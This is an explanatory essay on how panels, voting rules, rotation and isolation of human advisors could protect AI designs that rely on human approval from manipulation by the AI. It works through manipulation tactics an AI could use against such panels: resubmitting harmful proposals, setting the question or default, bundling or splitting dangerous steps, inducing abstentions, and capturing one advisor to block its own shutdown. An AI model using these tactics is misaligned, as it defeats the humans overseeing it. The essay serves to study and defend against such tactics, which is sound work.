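# Panels, rotation and isolation of human advisors as defenses against manipulation by AI

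## Why some AI designs depend on a human advisor, and how the advisor can fail

Several proposals for building safe AI depend on a human *advisor*, a person whom the AI asks for decisions, imitates, or relies on for approval. A *deferring design* hands a decision to the advisor when the AI is unsure which action is safe, and otherwise lets the AI act alone. An *imitating design* learns to act as the advisor would. Researchers have proved theorems about both designs, and these theorems assume, roughly, that the advisor's own choices avoid disaster. An AI that can influence the advisor can make that assumption false. *Manipulation* means influence by the AI that makes an advisor's judgment differ from what the advisor would reach without that influence.

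Institutions have long guarded against human error by involving more people or controlling whom they talk to. Courts seat juries and sometimes sequester them, and banks ask for a second signature. Designers of AI systems could likewise use a panel of advisors, shield them from the AI's other outputs, or replace them on a schedule. How much these measures protect against manipulation depends largely on whether a manipulation that works on one advisor tends to work on the others.

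### Why an AI would ask

Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees learn by trial and error, which works as long as the agent can recover from every mistake. A *trap* is an action or state whose harm is permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent has two actions. One earns a point each round the agent takes it, and the other permanently puts the agent in a state where it earns nothing. A second world is identical except that the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before its first move, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or ruin, so the agent can neither neglect it nor safely try it.

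The usual measure of performance here is *regret*, the gap between an agent's expected reward and what the best possible policy would earn. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than its running time. After the agent falls into a trap, its regret grows in proportion to time, because it loses some reward in every later round.

Much of the theory assumes this problem away. Some results assume that no traps exist, and others that the world resets after each episode. A subtler approach is to score the agent only on how well it does from whatever state it has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell then gets a perfect score, because all actions there are equally good. Kosoy notes that algorithms built for broad guarantees of this sort eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a video game, but not on a spaceship or in surgery, where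 a simulation may leave out a fatal detail.

So knowledge about traps has to come from outside the AI. Much of what people know about danger is tacit, so having a person available to answer questions as they arise is easier than having programmers try to write it all down.

The AI may also lack a correct statement of what people want. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) covers the case in which the advisor knows how the world works and what counts as reward, but the agent knows neither. Human values are too complicated for designers to specify in full. If a person gives out rewards by hand instead, the AI has an incentive to corrupt that person or the reward channel whenever it can get more reward by doing so.

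### Delegative reinforcement learning, step by step

Kosoy's 2019 scheme is the clearest example of a deferring design. The agent and the advisor share one set of actions, and only one of them acts at a time. The agent has one extra action, which is to delegate. When it delegates, the advisor picks an action from the shared set. The action has exactly the same effect as if the agent had picked it, and the agent sees both the choice and the result.

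The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one pairs a guess about how the world works with a guess about how the advisor behaves. From there the algorithm runs like this:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before taking an action, it goes through every hypothesis still in play and checks whether the advisor, under that hypothesis, might ever take the same action. If all of them allow it, the agent acts.
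3. If even one hypothesis rules the action out, the agent delegates.
4. The agent updates its beliefs on what it has seen and discards any hypothesis whose probability has dropped below a threshold.

This lets the agent tell the two swapped worlds apart with one question, which no amount of safe experiment could do. A careful advisor would never take the second action in the first world, or the first action in the second world. Each action is therefore ruled out by one hypothesis, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor takes the first action, which is impossible under the second hypothesis, so the agent drops that hypothesis and never needs to ask again.

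The advisor must be what Kosoy calls "sane", which means meeting two conditions in every state. First, the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, called a trap. Second, the advisor has some small probability, greater than a fixed number ε, of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The second condition is mild, but the first is strict because the probability of taking a trap action must be zero in every state.

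Kosoy proves two bounds for an agent with such an advisor. Both depend on the discount factor γ, which sets the weight the agent gives to later rounds and makes its planning horizon about 1/(1−γ) rounds. The bound on the share of achievable value that the agent loses shrinks in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4), and the bound on the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on lost value falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations rises only tenfold. Both bounds get worse as the number of hypotheses grows, and the proof covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions.

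A sane advisor can still be mediocre, so the agent shouldn't simply let the advisor decide everything. In a discussion of the 2017 version, Kosoy describes a world with three actions: one is a trap, one earns nothing and one earns a point. An advisor who avoids the trap but barely prefers the third action to the second is guaranteed only about half the available value. The agent watches until it can tell which action the advisor picks most often, then takes that action from then on, which brings it close to the maximum. Over t rounds, it needs to delegate to the advisor on the order of t^(2/3) times, or about ten thousand times in a million rounds, ignoring constants.

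This makes the design attractive but also vulnerable. The agent has no independent test of safety and treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it. If someone talks the advisor into a harmful action, the agent may learn that the action is acceptable and repeat it unsupervised.

### Mentors and imitation

Later work relaxes much of Kosoy's mathematics, but its agents still depend on a person. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each round has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand. They prove that in general an algorithm must either query its mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary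 setting without catastrophes, both the regret and the rate of queries fall towards zero.

The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to agents that must earn reward as well as survive, in worlds with infinitely many states. Since such an agent never meets quite the same state twice, it applies the mentor's answers to similar states and asks only when a situation looks unfamiliar. It aims to do about as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can end up better than its advisor. Plaut and colleagues present the agent's growing self-sufficiency as a strength, which it is if the mentor's answers are good. But the agent would also apply a manipulated answer to similar states, and it would have stopped asking the mentor about them.

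An imitating design tries to reproduce the person's choices without working out their goals. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, the person it copies. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with whatever probability remains. If one model gives two actions 70 and 30 percent and another gives them 50 and 50, the minimums are 50 and 30, so the imitator asks 20 percent of the time. The more the models disagree, the more often it asks. The main theorem limits the probability of any event under the imitator if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The theorem doesn't cover events that the demonstrator would have been likely to cause. In a toy experiment, the imitator handled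 restaurant requests for a travel agency with three clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Starting from about half a million candidate models, it asked for help roughly 487 times in 32,768 time steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit.

### Learning By Teaching

Watching a person cannot reveal all of their preferences, because people can only demonstrate preferences they are able to satisfy. Kosoy illustrates this with a bet in which you win $100 if you beat Kasparov at chess and pay $100 if you lose. If you decline, an AI that could win the game cannot tell whether you feared losing, did not want the money, or had something against chess.

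Kosoy's answer is a protocol called Learning By Teaching, which splits the human role in two. An *operator* acts on the outside world, and an advisor gives the operator advice. At any moment the AI chooses among three modes:

- Mode I: the advisor advises, the operator acts, and the AI contributes nothing.
- Mode II: the AI takes the advisor's place and gives the advice, and the operator still acts.
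- Mode III: the AI takes the operator's place and acts on the world directly.

The new learning happens in Mode II. Suppose the task is to find a matching between two networks, which is hard to produce but easy to check. The AI can guess what the operator wants, offer an answer, and see whether the operator accepts it. It works out what the task was from the guesses that succeed, and can then do it alone.

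However, a manipulated operator also changes behaviour after hearing from the AI. Kosoy acknowledges that some advice might corrupt the operator and do irreversible damage. The proposal applies the protection from delegative reinforcement learning twice. The AI learns from the advisor which advice is safe to give, and from the operator which actions are safe to take. The advisor and operator do not form a panel, since they have different jobs and never judge the same proposal. The argument therefore needs both of them to remain uncorrupted.

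### Where manipulation enters

In Kosoy's 2019 formal model, the advisor is a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state of the world. An agent can't argue with the rule, so the model represents manipulation as the agent steering the world into a state where the rule gives bad answers. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor's behaviour no longer carries useful information. Its examples are sabotage of the channel between the person and the AI, manipulation of the person, and replacement of the person by someone or something else. *Corruption* of an advisor, more narrowly, is a lasting change after which the advisor's judgments no longer reflect their original values or good sense.

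*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) treats corruption of the advisor as another kind of trap. The advisor must avoid traps, sometimes choose well, and never take an action that could lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupted one. At least one near-optimal action must also be certain to keep the state uncorrupted. The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single inescapable state worth zero reward, then follows the ordinary argument. An agent that takes only actions the advisor might take will not corrupt the advisor, because an uncorrupted advisor never takes an action that could do so.

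Kosoy calls the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", since it presupposes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. Kosoy has since suggested a weaker version in which corruption comes in degrees and occurs at a low rate even when the advisor works alone. The model also assumes that delegating has no side effects, which cannot be quite true, because the advisor will at least remember being asked. In practice, the AI also needs a very fine-grained model of the advisor to recognise a manipulative message as something the advisor would never write, because a manipulative paragraph may differ from an honest one by a few words.

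In the discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor questioned the assumption that there is an advisor who avoids catastrophic actions and sometimes takes optimal ones. She argued that such an advisor would need to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its model of the world, because that model affects which actions are catastrophic.

Kosoy conceded much of this, saying that it may be reasonable to assume that an advisor acts sanely when left alone, but not when working alongside the AI. Even if the AI did exactly what the advisor would have done, the advisor would not see the reasoning behind its actions and could not take over the plan partway through. Kosoy proposed that the advisor record their reasoning in a kind of "diary", which the AI must then keep up as well. Taylor replied that the AI also changes the world the advisor has to judge,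 and gave the example of asking an advisor who does not understand nuclear reactors to judge a plan to build one. Kosoy answered that an advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of one, so neither would the AI.

That answer deals with ignorance better than with manipulation. Relying on the AI's explanations makes the advisor more likely to understand the plan, but also more likely to be persuaded of something false. In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy (2023) moves on from this design to a newer candidate called Physicalist Superimitation, which aims to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. Kosoy thinks most of the agenda's work still lies ahead.

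### Slips, attacks and corruption

A human advisor can fail by chance or because of an *attack*, a message or series of messages that makes an advisor fail consistently. An error rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose Ana and Ben each approve one harmful proposal in a hundred. Ana errs by chance, because she was tired or skipped a page, and would almost certainly refuse the same proposal if she saw it again the next day. Ben always refuses ninety-nine of the proposals and always approves the hundredth, which contains an attack, because of something in its wording.

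An AI looking for approval has different options with Ana and Ben. With Ana, it can only keep resubmitting. At a one percent chance per try, a hundred tries give it about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, so chance errors can also do harm if nobody limits the tries. With Ben, it needs to find the right wording only once. A corrupted advisor keeps approving harmful proposals even after the message that corrupted them is gone, and judges plainly worded proposals no more reliably than slick ones.

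Kosoy's models allow for some of these failures. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the advisor may enter a trap by chance, as long as the probability shrinks fast enough as the planning horizon grows. Separate states represent lasting corruption of the advisor. The models are least suited to a single persuasive message that fools an otherwise healthy advisor. The 2019 model assumes that a sane advisor takes a trapping action with probability zero in every state, including the one where that message is on the screen, so one successful attack violates the assumption.

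Extra people help in different ways with each kind of failure. A second opinion catches most slips, but it catches an attack only if the attack fails on the second person. A corrupted advisor remains a problem until somebody notices and replaces them.

### Five advisors and one proposal

Suppose an AI wants to release a modified bacterium to break down an oil spill, and the release can't be undone. The AI submits a proposal with a supporting argument to five advisors. Each votes to approve or reject it, and a fixed rule turns the five votes into a decision. A decision to release a harmful bacterium is a *false approval*, and a decision to reject a release that is a good idea is a *false rejection*. Suppose also that the bacterium is harmful and that the supporting argument would have persuaded a lone advisor.

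A *panel* of five advisors should protect against one who is careless or deceived, since under most voting rules the AI must also win over some of the other four. Isolation, or *sequestration*, shields each advisor from every influence of the AI except the proposal itself, so that nothing the AI has written or done elsewhere can prepare them to agree. *Rotation* replaces the advisors on a schedule, before long contact with the AI can change how they judge.

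## Majority, unanimity and veto rules when advisors fail independently

Whether the AI may release its bacterium depends on the voting rule as well as on the five advisors. If four approve and one objects, a majority rule allows the release, but a *veto rule* blocks it because a single objection is enough to stop a proposal. These rules are easiest to compare if we assume that advisors err only by chance and that one advisor's error doesn't make another's more likely.

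### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the founding result about group decisions in 1785. It concerns a group that votes by majority between two answers, one of them correct, and it rests on two assumptions. *Competence* means that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half. *Independence* means that learning whether one voter was right gives no clue about the others. If both hold, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd numbers, which avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most come up correct.

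When advisors fail independently, adding more of them to a majority vote quickly reduces its error rate. If each advisor errs 10 percent of the time, a majority vote of three errs 2.8 percent of the time, a vote of five 0.86 percent, and a vote of seven 0.27 percent.

Independence is doubtful in practice, since voters often share the same misleading evidence. Competence is also in doubt when an AI is trying to persuade the voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who judges most cases correctly may still misjudge most cases of a special kind, such as trials in which a lying witness seems honest. A proposal backed by a manipulative argument is much like such a trial. Suppose the argument independently persuades each advisor with probability 60 percent. A majority of a five-member panel then approves the harmful proposal 68 percent of the time, and a majority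 of an eleven-member panel 75 percent. Adding advisors makes a majority rule worse here because Condorcet's theorem reverses when voters are more often wrong than right. If any one advisor could veto the proposal, the chance of approval would be about 8 percent with five advisors and 0.4 percent with eleven.

Ordinary AI mistakes seem to be less of a threat to competence. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), pathologists marked cells with an AI's help, and the AI's false detections led more of them to the same wrong answer. Most of those false detections did not mislead a majority of participants, so a majority vote would have rejected them. However, that AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

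### Counting approvals

A majority rule belongs to a family of *k-of-n rules*, which accept a proposal if at least k of the n advisors approve it. If each advisor approves with probability p, independently of the others, the panel accepts with probability

P(accept) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j advisors out of n. For a harmful proposal, p is the advisor's rate of false approval. For a good proposal, it is one minus the rate of false rejection.

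Suppose each of five advisors has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a release, whether it is harmful or good. A majority rule lets a harmful release through if at least three advisors err, which has probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.856 percent. A veto rule lets it through only if all five err, which has probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. However, a veto rule also refuses a good release if even one advisor errs, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

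| Approvals needed out of five | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 (majority rule) | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 (veto rule) | 0.001% | 41% |

A bigger panel makes the top and bottom rows more extreme. With ten such advisors, a veto rule refuses 65 percent of good proposals.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) describes the same trade-off inside companies. It compares a strict firm, in which two reviewers must both approve a project, with a lenient one, in which a project that one reviewer turns down can go to another. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, the chance of acceptance is p² in the strict firm and p(2 − p) in the lenient one. If each reviewer wrongly approves 10 percent of bad projects, the strict firm accepts 1 percent of them and the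 lenient firm accepts 19 percent. If an AI can take a refused proposal to a different advisor, the lenient firm's odds apply, whatever the official rule.

A group can also end up with a one-approval rule without choosing it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group of well-meaning agents, any of whom could launch an initiative that affects everyone. If each acts on personal judgment, the initiative goes ahead more often than is best, because the most optimistic member decides. If any member can veto the initiative, the most pessimistic member decides instead.

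### When irreversible harm justifies a veto

How strict a voting rule should be depends on how bad each type of error is and how common harmful proposals are. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) combines these into one number, κ, which is the odds that a proposal is harmful multiplied by how many times worse a false approval is than a false rejection. The best rule minimizes the false rejection rate plus κ times the false approval rate.

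For the five advisors, raising the number of required approvals from three to four reduces false approvals by 0.81 percentage points and increases false rejections by 7.29 points, which is worthwhile only if κ is above 9. Raising it from four to five is worthwhile only if κ is above 729. If κ is above 59,049, the panel should refuse everything, because even a unanimous vote is too weak to justify going ahead.

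If half of all proposals are harmful, a veto rule is best only when a false approval is more than 729 times as bad as a false rejection. If only one proposal in ten is harmful, the ratio must exceed 6,561. Most business decisions fall far below these ratios, but traps can reach them. For example, wrongly approving a release may permanently damage a coastline, while wrongly refusing it may cause only a few weeks' delay.

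The case for strict rules is stronger when the AI can try repeatedly. If it can resubmit a harmful proposal a hundred times, and the advisors' errors are independent from one attempt to the next, it has a 58 percent chance of getting past the majority rule at least once, compared with about 0.1 percent for the veto rule.

Kosoy's delegative design is unusually tolerant of false rejections because its advisor only needs to choose well occasionally. A veto rule would therefore suit a panel that replaced this advisor, since the five advisors would still pass 59 percent of good proposals. Their false approval rate would be tiny, but the theorem requires it to be zero.

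Li and Hai also tested matching the rule to the costs, using 28 language models as judges. The models approved or rejected items such as computer programs, solutions to math problems and factual claims. With majority voting, the average loss was 60.25 on the study's scale. Choosing the threshold by cost, while assuming that errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and allowing for shared errors reduced it further to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from taking costs into account. The test covered only values of κ from 0.25 to 4, not the extreme values that would justify a veto.

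### Harmful refusals and blocked shutdowns

The case for vetoes depends on refusal being fairly safe. Suppose the oil will reach a bird colony tomorrow and wipe out the last breeding population of a species. Refusing a good release would then be as irreversible as approving a bad one. If the two errors are about equally harmful, and good and harmful proposals are about equally common, κ is close to 1 and the majority rule is the best of the five.

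A veto can also protect the AI from its overseers. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) models groups in which some members prefer the status quo regardless of the evidence. Under unanimity, one such member can block every reform, so an AI that wants to avoid being shut down would need to win over only one advisor. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of winning over each of five advisors, it blocks a shutdown that requires unanimity 41 percent of the time. It blocks the shutdown 0.86 percent of the time if a majority can order it, and 0.001 percent of the time if any single advisor can.

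It makes sense to require many approvals for starting something dangerous and few for stopping it, although a careless or manipulated advisor could then stop an AI that is running a hospital's power supply. It is also hard to say how many approvals a correction to the AI's goals should need. One captured advisor shouldn't be able to block a sound correction, but one advisor also shouldn't be able to push through a harmful change presented as a correction.

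### Strategic voting under unanimity

All these figures depend on advisors voting for what they individually believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a juror who wants the right verdict may have reason to vote against their own belief, and that juries can then convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule. The argument also applies to a veto rule, because acting requires every advisor's approval just as convicting requires every juror's vote.

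Suppose Ana, one of the five advisors, thinks the release is harmful. Her objection changes the result only if the other four approve, because otherwise somebody else has already blocked it. So she considers only that case. If the others vote honestly and are each right 90 percent of the time, their four approvals favor the release by 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. Her own doubt counts 9 to 1 against it. The combined odds are 729 to 1 that the release is good, so Ana should approve it despite her doubts.

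The trouble is that the others can reason the same way. If everyone approved regardless, approvals would carry no information and Ana should go back to trusting her own judgment. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, doubtful advisors approve some of the time. Call that probability s. Each advisor then approves a good release with probability 0.9 + 0.1s and a harmful one with probability 0.1 + 0.9s. If half of all proposals are harmful and Ana considers both errors equally bad, she is indifferent between approving and objecting when

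0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1s)⁴ = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9s)⁴.

The solution is s ≈ 0.50. Five strategic advisors therefore approve a harmful release about 5 percent of the time, nearly six times the rate under majority rule, and still refuse 23 percent of good releases. Adding advisors raises the rate of false approvals towards a limit of 8.4 percent, because each advisor has more reason to defer to the rest.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, with groups of three or six people who voted under majority or unanimity rules, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicted. But the groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction.

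Even one advisor who votes for what she believes may prevent most false approvals. If the other four follow the strategic recipe, false approvals fall from 5 percent to 0.9 percent, about the same as under majority rule. With two such advisors, they fall below 0.2 percent.

Changing the procedure also weakens the result. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds mistrials and limited communication between jurors to the model. Under general conditions, honest voting is then an equilibrium, and verdicts are better under unanimity than under any other rule. The possibility of a mistrial changes Ana's reasoning because her lone objection leads to another vote instead of a final refusal. Communication lets her learn what the others think instead of inferring it from a hypothetical tie. Bouton and colleagues note that the version with communication requires members to have very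 similar preferences. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* reports Feddersen's own view that the model is abstract, leaves out deliberation and doesn't describe how jurors reason.

This probably does not carry over very far to advisors in the cases where vetoes are most useful. If the advisors consider a false approval about four times as bad as a false rejection, a veto rule again produces fewer false approvals than majority rule, even with strategic voting. If they consider it more than 729 times as bad, they have no reason to vote against their own judgment. A veto also becomes the best rule for five honest voters at that threshold.

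Ana's reasoning also depends on trusting the other approvals. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the AI has already won over all four of the others, whether or not the release is good. Her odds in favor of the release then drop from 729 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* takes this further by modeling the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if its judges voted unanimously to convict. A captured court convicts unanimously whatever the truth, so a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of guilt than a vote with one dissenter. For five voters who are each right 90 percent of the time, unanimity becomes the weaker evidence once the chance of capture exceeds about 1 in 1,250. Dewan's rule only works if dissent is hard to fake, because an AI that knew about the rule could try to leave one advisor unconvinced.

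Designers can make strategic voting less likely by asking each advisor whether the proposal is harmful, without revealing how the answers will be combined. Otherwise, the AI could encourage strategic voting by telling a doubtful advisor that her objection matters only if four competent colleagues saw no problem.

### Abstention, weighted votes and larger panels

Under a plain veto rule, an advisor with a mild doubt has to either approve or block the proposal. Bouton and colleagues suggest a *k-Veto* rule, which lets members consent, dissent or veto, and adopts a proposal if at least k members consent and nobody vetoes. The doubtful advisor can then dissent, withholding support without single-handedly blocking the proposal. Bouton and colleagues prove that groups do at least as well under the simple-majority version as under ordinary unanimity. The European Union already uses a rule of this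 type for some foreign policy decisions.

Suppose advisors who wrongly doubt a good proposal veto it one time in ten, those who spot a harmful proposal veto it half the time, and both otherwise dissent. With five advisors, if approval requires three consents and no vetoes, the false approval rate is 0.23 percent and the false rejection rate is 5.5 percent. Both rates fall between those of majority rule and those of a rule requiring four approvals out of five. The weakness is that persuading an advisor to dissent rather than veto may be much easier than persuading her to approve.

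Abstentions are risky if the rule counts only votes cast. If two of the five advisors abstain, two approvals make a majority, and the rate of false approval rises from 0.86 to 2.8 percent. An AI could encourage abstentions by making its proposals long and technical. Counting an abstention as a refusal removes that incentive. The worst arrangement is silent consent, where a proposal passes if nobody objects, because an advisor who never opened the message counts as a supporter.

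Weighted voting gives better advisors more influence. With independent errors, equal costs and equal numbers of good and harmful proposals, the best weight for an advisor who is right with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An expert who errs 1 percent of the time then has about 2.1 times the weight of a colleague who errs 10 percent of the time. But on a panel of one expert and four such colleagues, the expert and one colleague can outvote the other three, so the AI needs to win over only two people instead of three if one of them is the expert. A good record on ordinary proposals may also be a poor predictor of how well the expert resists an attack.

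Another way to use more people is to bring them in only when the first few disagree. Three advisors decide if they are unanimous, and otherwise the question goes to seven new ones, who decide by majority. If each advisor errs 10 percent of the time, the first three split 27 percent of the time, so the average decision takes 4.9 votes. The overall error rate is 0.17 percent, about a fifth of the rate for a five-advisor majority, which uses slightly more votes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) treat this kind of saving as part of the design problem, weighing better decisions against the cost of more evaluation. The rule doesn't protect against an attack that persuades all three of the first advisors, because the question then never reaches the larger panel.

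Adding advisors as the stakes rise closes that gap. The Sanhedrin system used three judges for money cases, twenty-three for capital charges and seventy-one for the gravest matters. Dewan explains that a graver verdict is worth more to someone trying to corrupt the court, so the court needs enough judges that bribing them costs more than the verdict is worth. This works against an AI only to the extent that persuading each extra advisor takes extra work. Someone other than the AI also has to decide how high the stakes are.

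A panel also needs a rule for what happens when its members can't agree. In forty-nine US states, as Povilonis (2026) notes, a serious criminal case needs a unanimous jury both to convict and to acquit, and anything else leaves the jury hung. If advisors followed the same rule, with a new panel of five after every split, chance errors would make the final decision wrong only 0.0017 percent of the time in either direction, after an average of 8.5 individual votes. But if the AI's argument persuades each advisor with probability 60 percent, calling new panels until one is unanimous would lead to approval of the harmful proposal 88 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if the first split counts as a refusal.

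### Who sets the question and the default

Under a veto rule, a divided panel keeps the existing arrangement. If the AI has been releasing small amounts of the bacterium as a trial, the same five people can answer no to both "Shall we start?" and "Shall we stop?" An AI that chooses which question to ask can pick the outcome without persuading anyone. Before the AI submits anything, people therefore need to fix the default as a particular physical state, such as the bacterium staying in its tank.

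With more than two options, the order of voting can matter just as much. Suppose three advisors are choosing between the bacterium, a chemical dispersant and skimming the oil off by boat:

- Ana ranks them bacterium, dispersant, skimming.
- Ben ranks them dispersant, skimming, bacterium.
- Chen ranks them skimming, bacterium, dispersant.

Majorities of the three advisors prefer the bacterium to the dispersant, the dispersant to skimming, and skimming to the bacterium. If they vote first between the dispersant and skimming, the dispersant wins and then loses to the bacterium. If they vote first between the bacterium and the dispersant, the bacterium wins and then loses to skimming. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore picks the winner, even though all three advisors vote honestly. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only questions with two answers.

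An AI could also bundle a harmful step with several attractive ones, so that the advisors can't refuse the harmful step without refusing the rest. Or it could divide a dangerous plan into twenty steps that each look harmless, so that nobody votes on the whole plan.

Courts have dealt with some of these problems by fixing the procedure in advance. In the Sanhedrin's capital trials, as Dewan describes them, the case opened with arguments for the defense, and the most junior judges voted first so that they couldn't defer to their seniors. Acquittal required a margin of one vote and conviction a margin of two, and judges could change their votes only towards acquittal. A panel of advisors could borrow most of these rules. A person could present the case against a proposal before anyone reads the AI's case for it. Letting advisors withdraw an approval but never reverse a refusal would stop the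 AI from pressing holdouts until they gave in.

Even when the wording, order and default are fixed, the AI chooses what to propose. If five advisors decide by majority, each errs 10 percent of the time, and one proposal in ten is harmful, about 0.1 percent of approved proposals will be harmful. If the AI instead submits nine harmful proposals for every good one, that share rises to 7 percent.

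## What can be proved when only some advisors are corrupted

The error rates so far describe advisors who make mistakes by chance. A corrupted advisor may instead vote every time in whatever way does the most harm. To handle this kind of failure, engineers who build systems from unreliable parts assume that at most q of the n parts have failed and will behave as badly as possible, then check whether the rest can still produce the right answer.

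Suppose n advisors vote on a proposal, at most q of them are corrupted, and the others always judge correctly. A harmful proposal then gets at most q approvals, so a rule that requires more than q blocks it. A good proposal gets at least n − q approvals, so it passes if the rule requires no more than that. A rule can do both only if n is greater than 2q. A panel of five under majority rule can therefore withstand two corrupted advisors, even if the two conspire. Requiring unanimous approval would block a harmful proposal even with four of the five corrupted, but it would also let a single corrupted advisor block every good proposal.

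The weak point is the assumption that uncorrupted advisors always judge correctly. If two of five advisors are corrupted and the other three each err independently 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong whenever any of the three errs, or 27 percent of the time. With one corrupted advisor the rate is 5.2 percent, and with none it is 0.86 percent. A panel of nine with two corrupted members errs 2.6 percent of the time, so a panel that may include corrupted members needs more honest members than it takes to outvote them, to allow for ordinary mistakes.

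### Reliability amplification

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was looking for ways to build a capable decision-maker out of many weaker ones. Combining them adds up their chances of failure. If a decision depends on 100 pieces of work, each piece goes wrong with probability 0.1 percent, and one bad piece spoils the result, the decision goes wrong about 9.5 percent of the time. *Reliability amplification* was Christiano's proposal for winning back the lost reliability:

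1. Draw three agents at random from a pool in which each has a small probability ε of being adversarial.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Suppose each of three agents independently has a probability ε of 1 percent of being adversarial. All three are sound in 97 percent of draws, exactly one is adversarial in 2.9 percent, and two or more are adversarial in 0.03 percent. The vote fails whenever two or more are adversarial. If the choice were random when exactly one is adversarial, a third of those cases would fail too, and the overall failure rate would be back at about 1 percent. In the best case, the two sound agents always recognize good proposals, so none of those cases fails and the overall rate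 is 0.03 percent, or roughly 3ε². Christiano expects sound agents to recognize each other's good proposals only imperfectly. If the vote fails in a tenth of the cases with one adversary, the overall rate is 0.32 percent, and repeating the procedure might lower it further.

A bad proposal can win when honest advisors split their votes among several good ones. In the oil spill example, suppose Chen is adversarial and proposes releasing the harmful bacterium, while Ana and Ben propose two sound plans, skimming and a dispersant. If Ana and Ben approve both sound plans, each plan gets at least two votes and the bacterium gets one. If they approve only their own, the result can be a three-way tie, and a random tie-break picks the bacterium a third of the time. Ordinary redundant computing avoids this problem because there is one correct answer and all working machines give it. Christiano describes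 an extreme case with 99 good answers and one bad one, where agents that pick at random and can't recognize one another's good answers can never get their failure rate below 1 percent.

Even when Ana and Ben cooperate, Chen can break the tie between their two plans. That does little damage if Chen understands no more than they do. A much cleverer adversary could favor whichever plan has a flaw that Ana and Ben have both missed, so Christiano also requires the agents to have roughly balanced abilities. A panel of people seems to meet this condition, unless the AI is coaching Chen.

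Sequences of decisions are harder. If each advisor has a long clean-up plan in mind and the panel adopts Ana's first step, only Ana knows what the second step should be. The panel then depends on her, and the others can't take over if she fails. Christiano proposes that the agents work out a shared version of the plan that any of them could continue, much like the diary that Kosoy wanted an advisor to keep. This discussion leaves each agent less time to think about the decision itself.

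Christiano gives an informal argument, not a theorem, and warns that the problem as stated would prove impossible if formalized. The argument also assumes that ε is small on every question. On questions where each agent is more likely to fail than not, voting makes failure more likely, just as majority rule does when advisors are easily persuaded. Christiano treats such questions separately, as a problem of security amplification.

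### Cross-checking corrupt rewards

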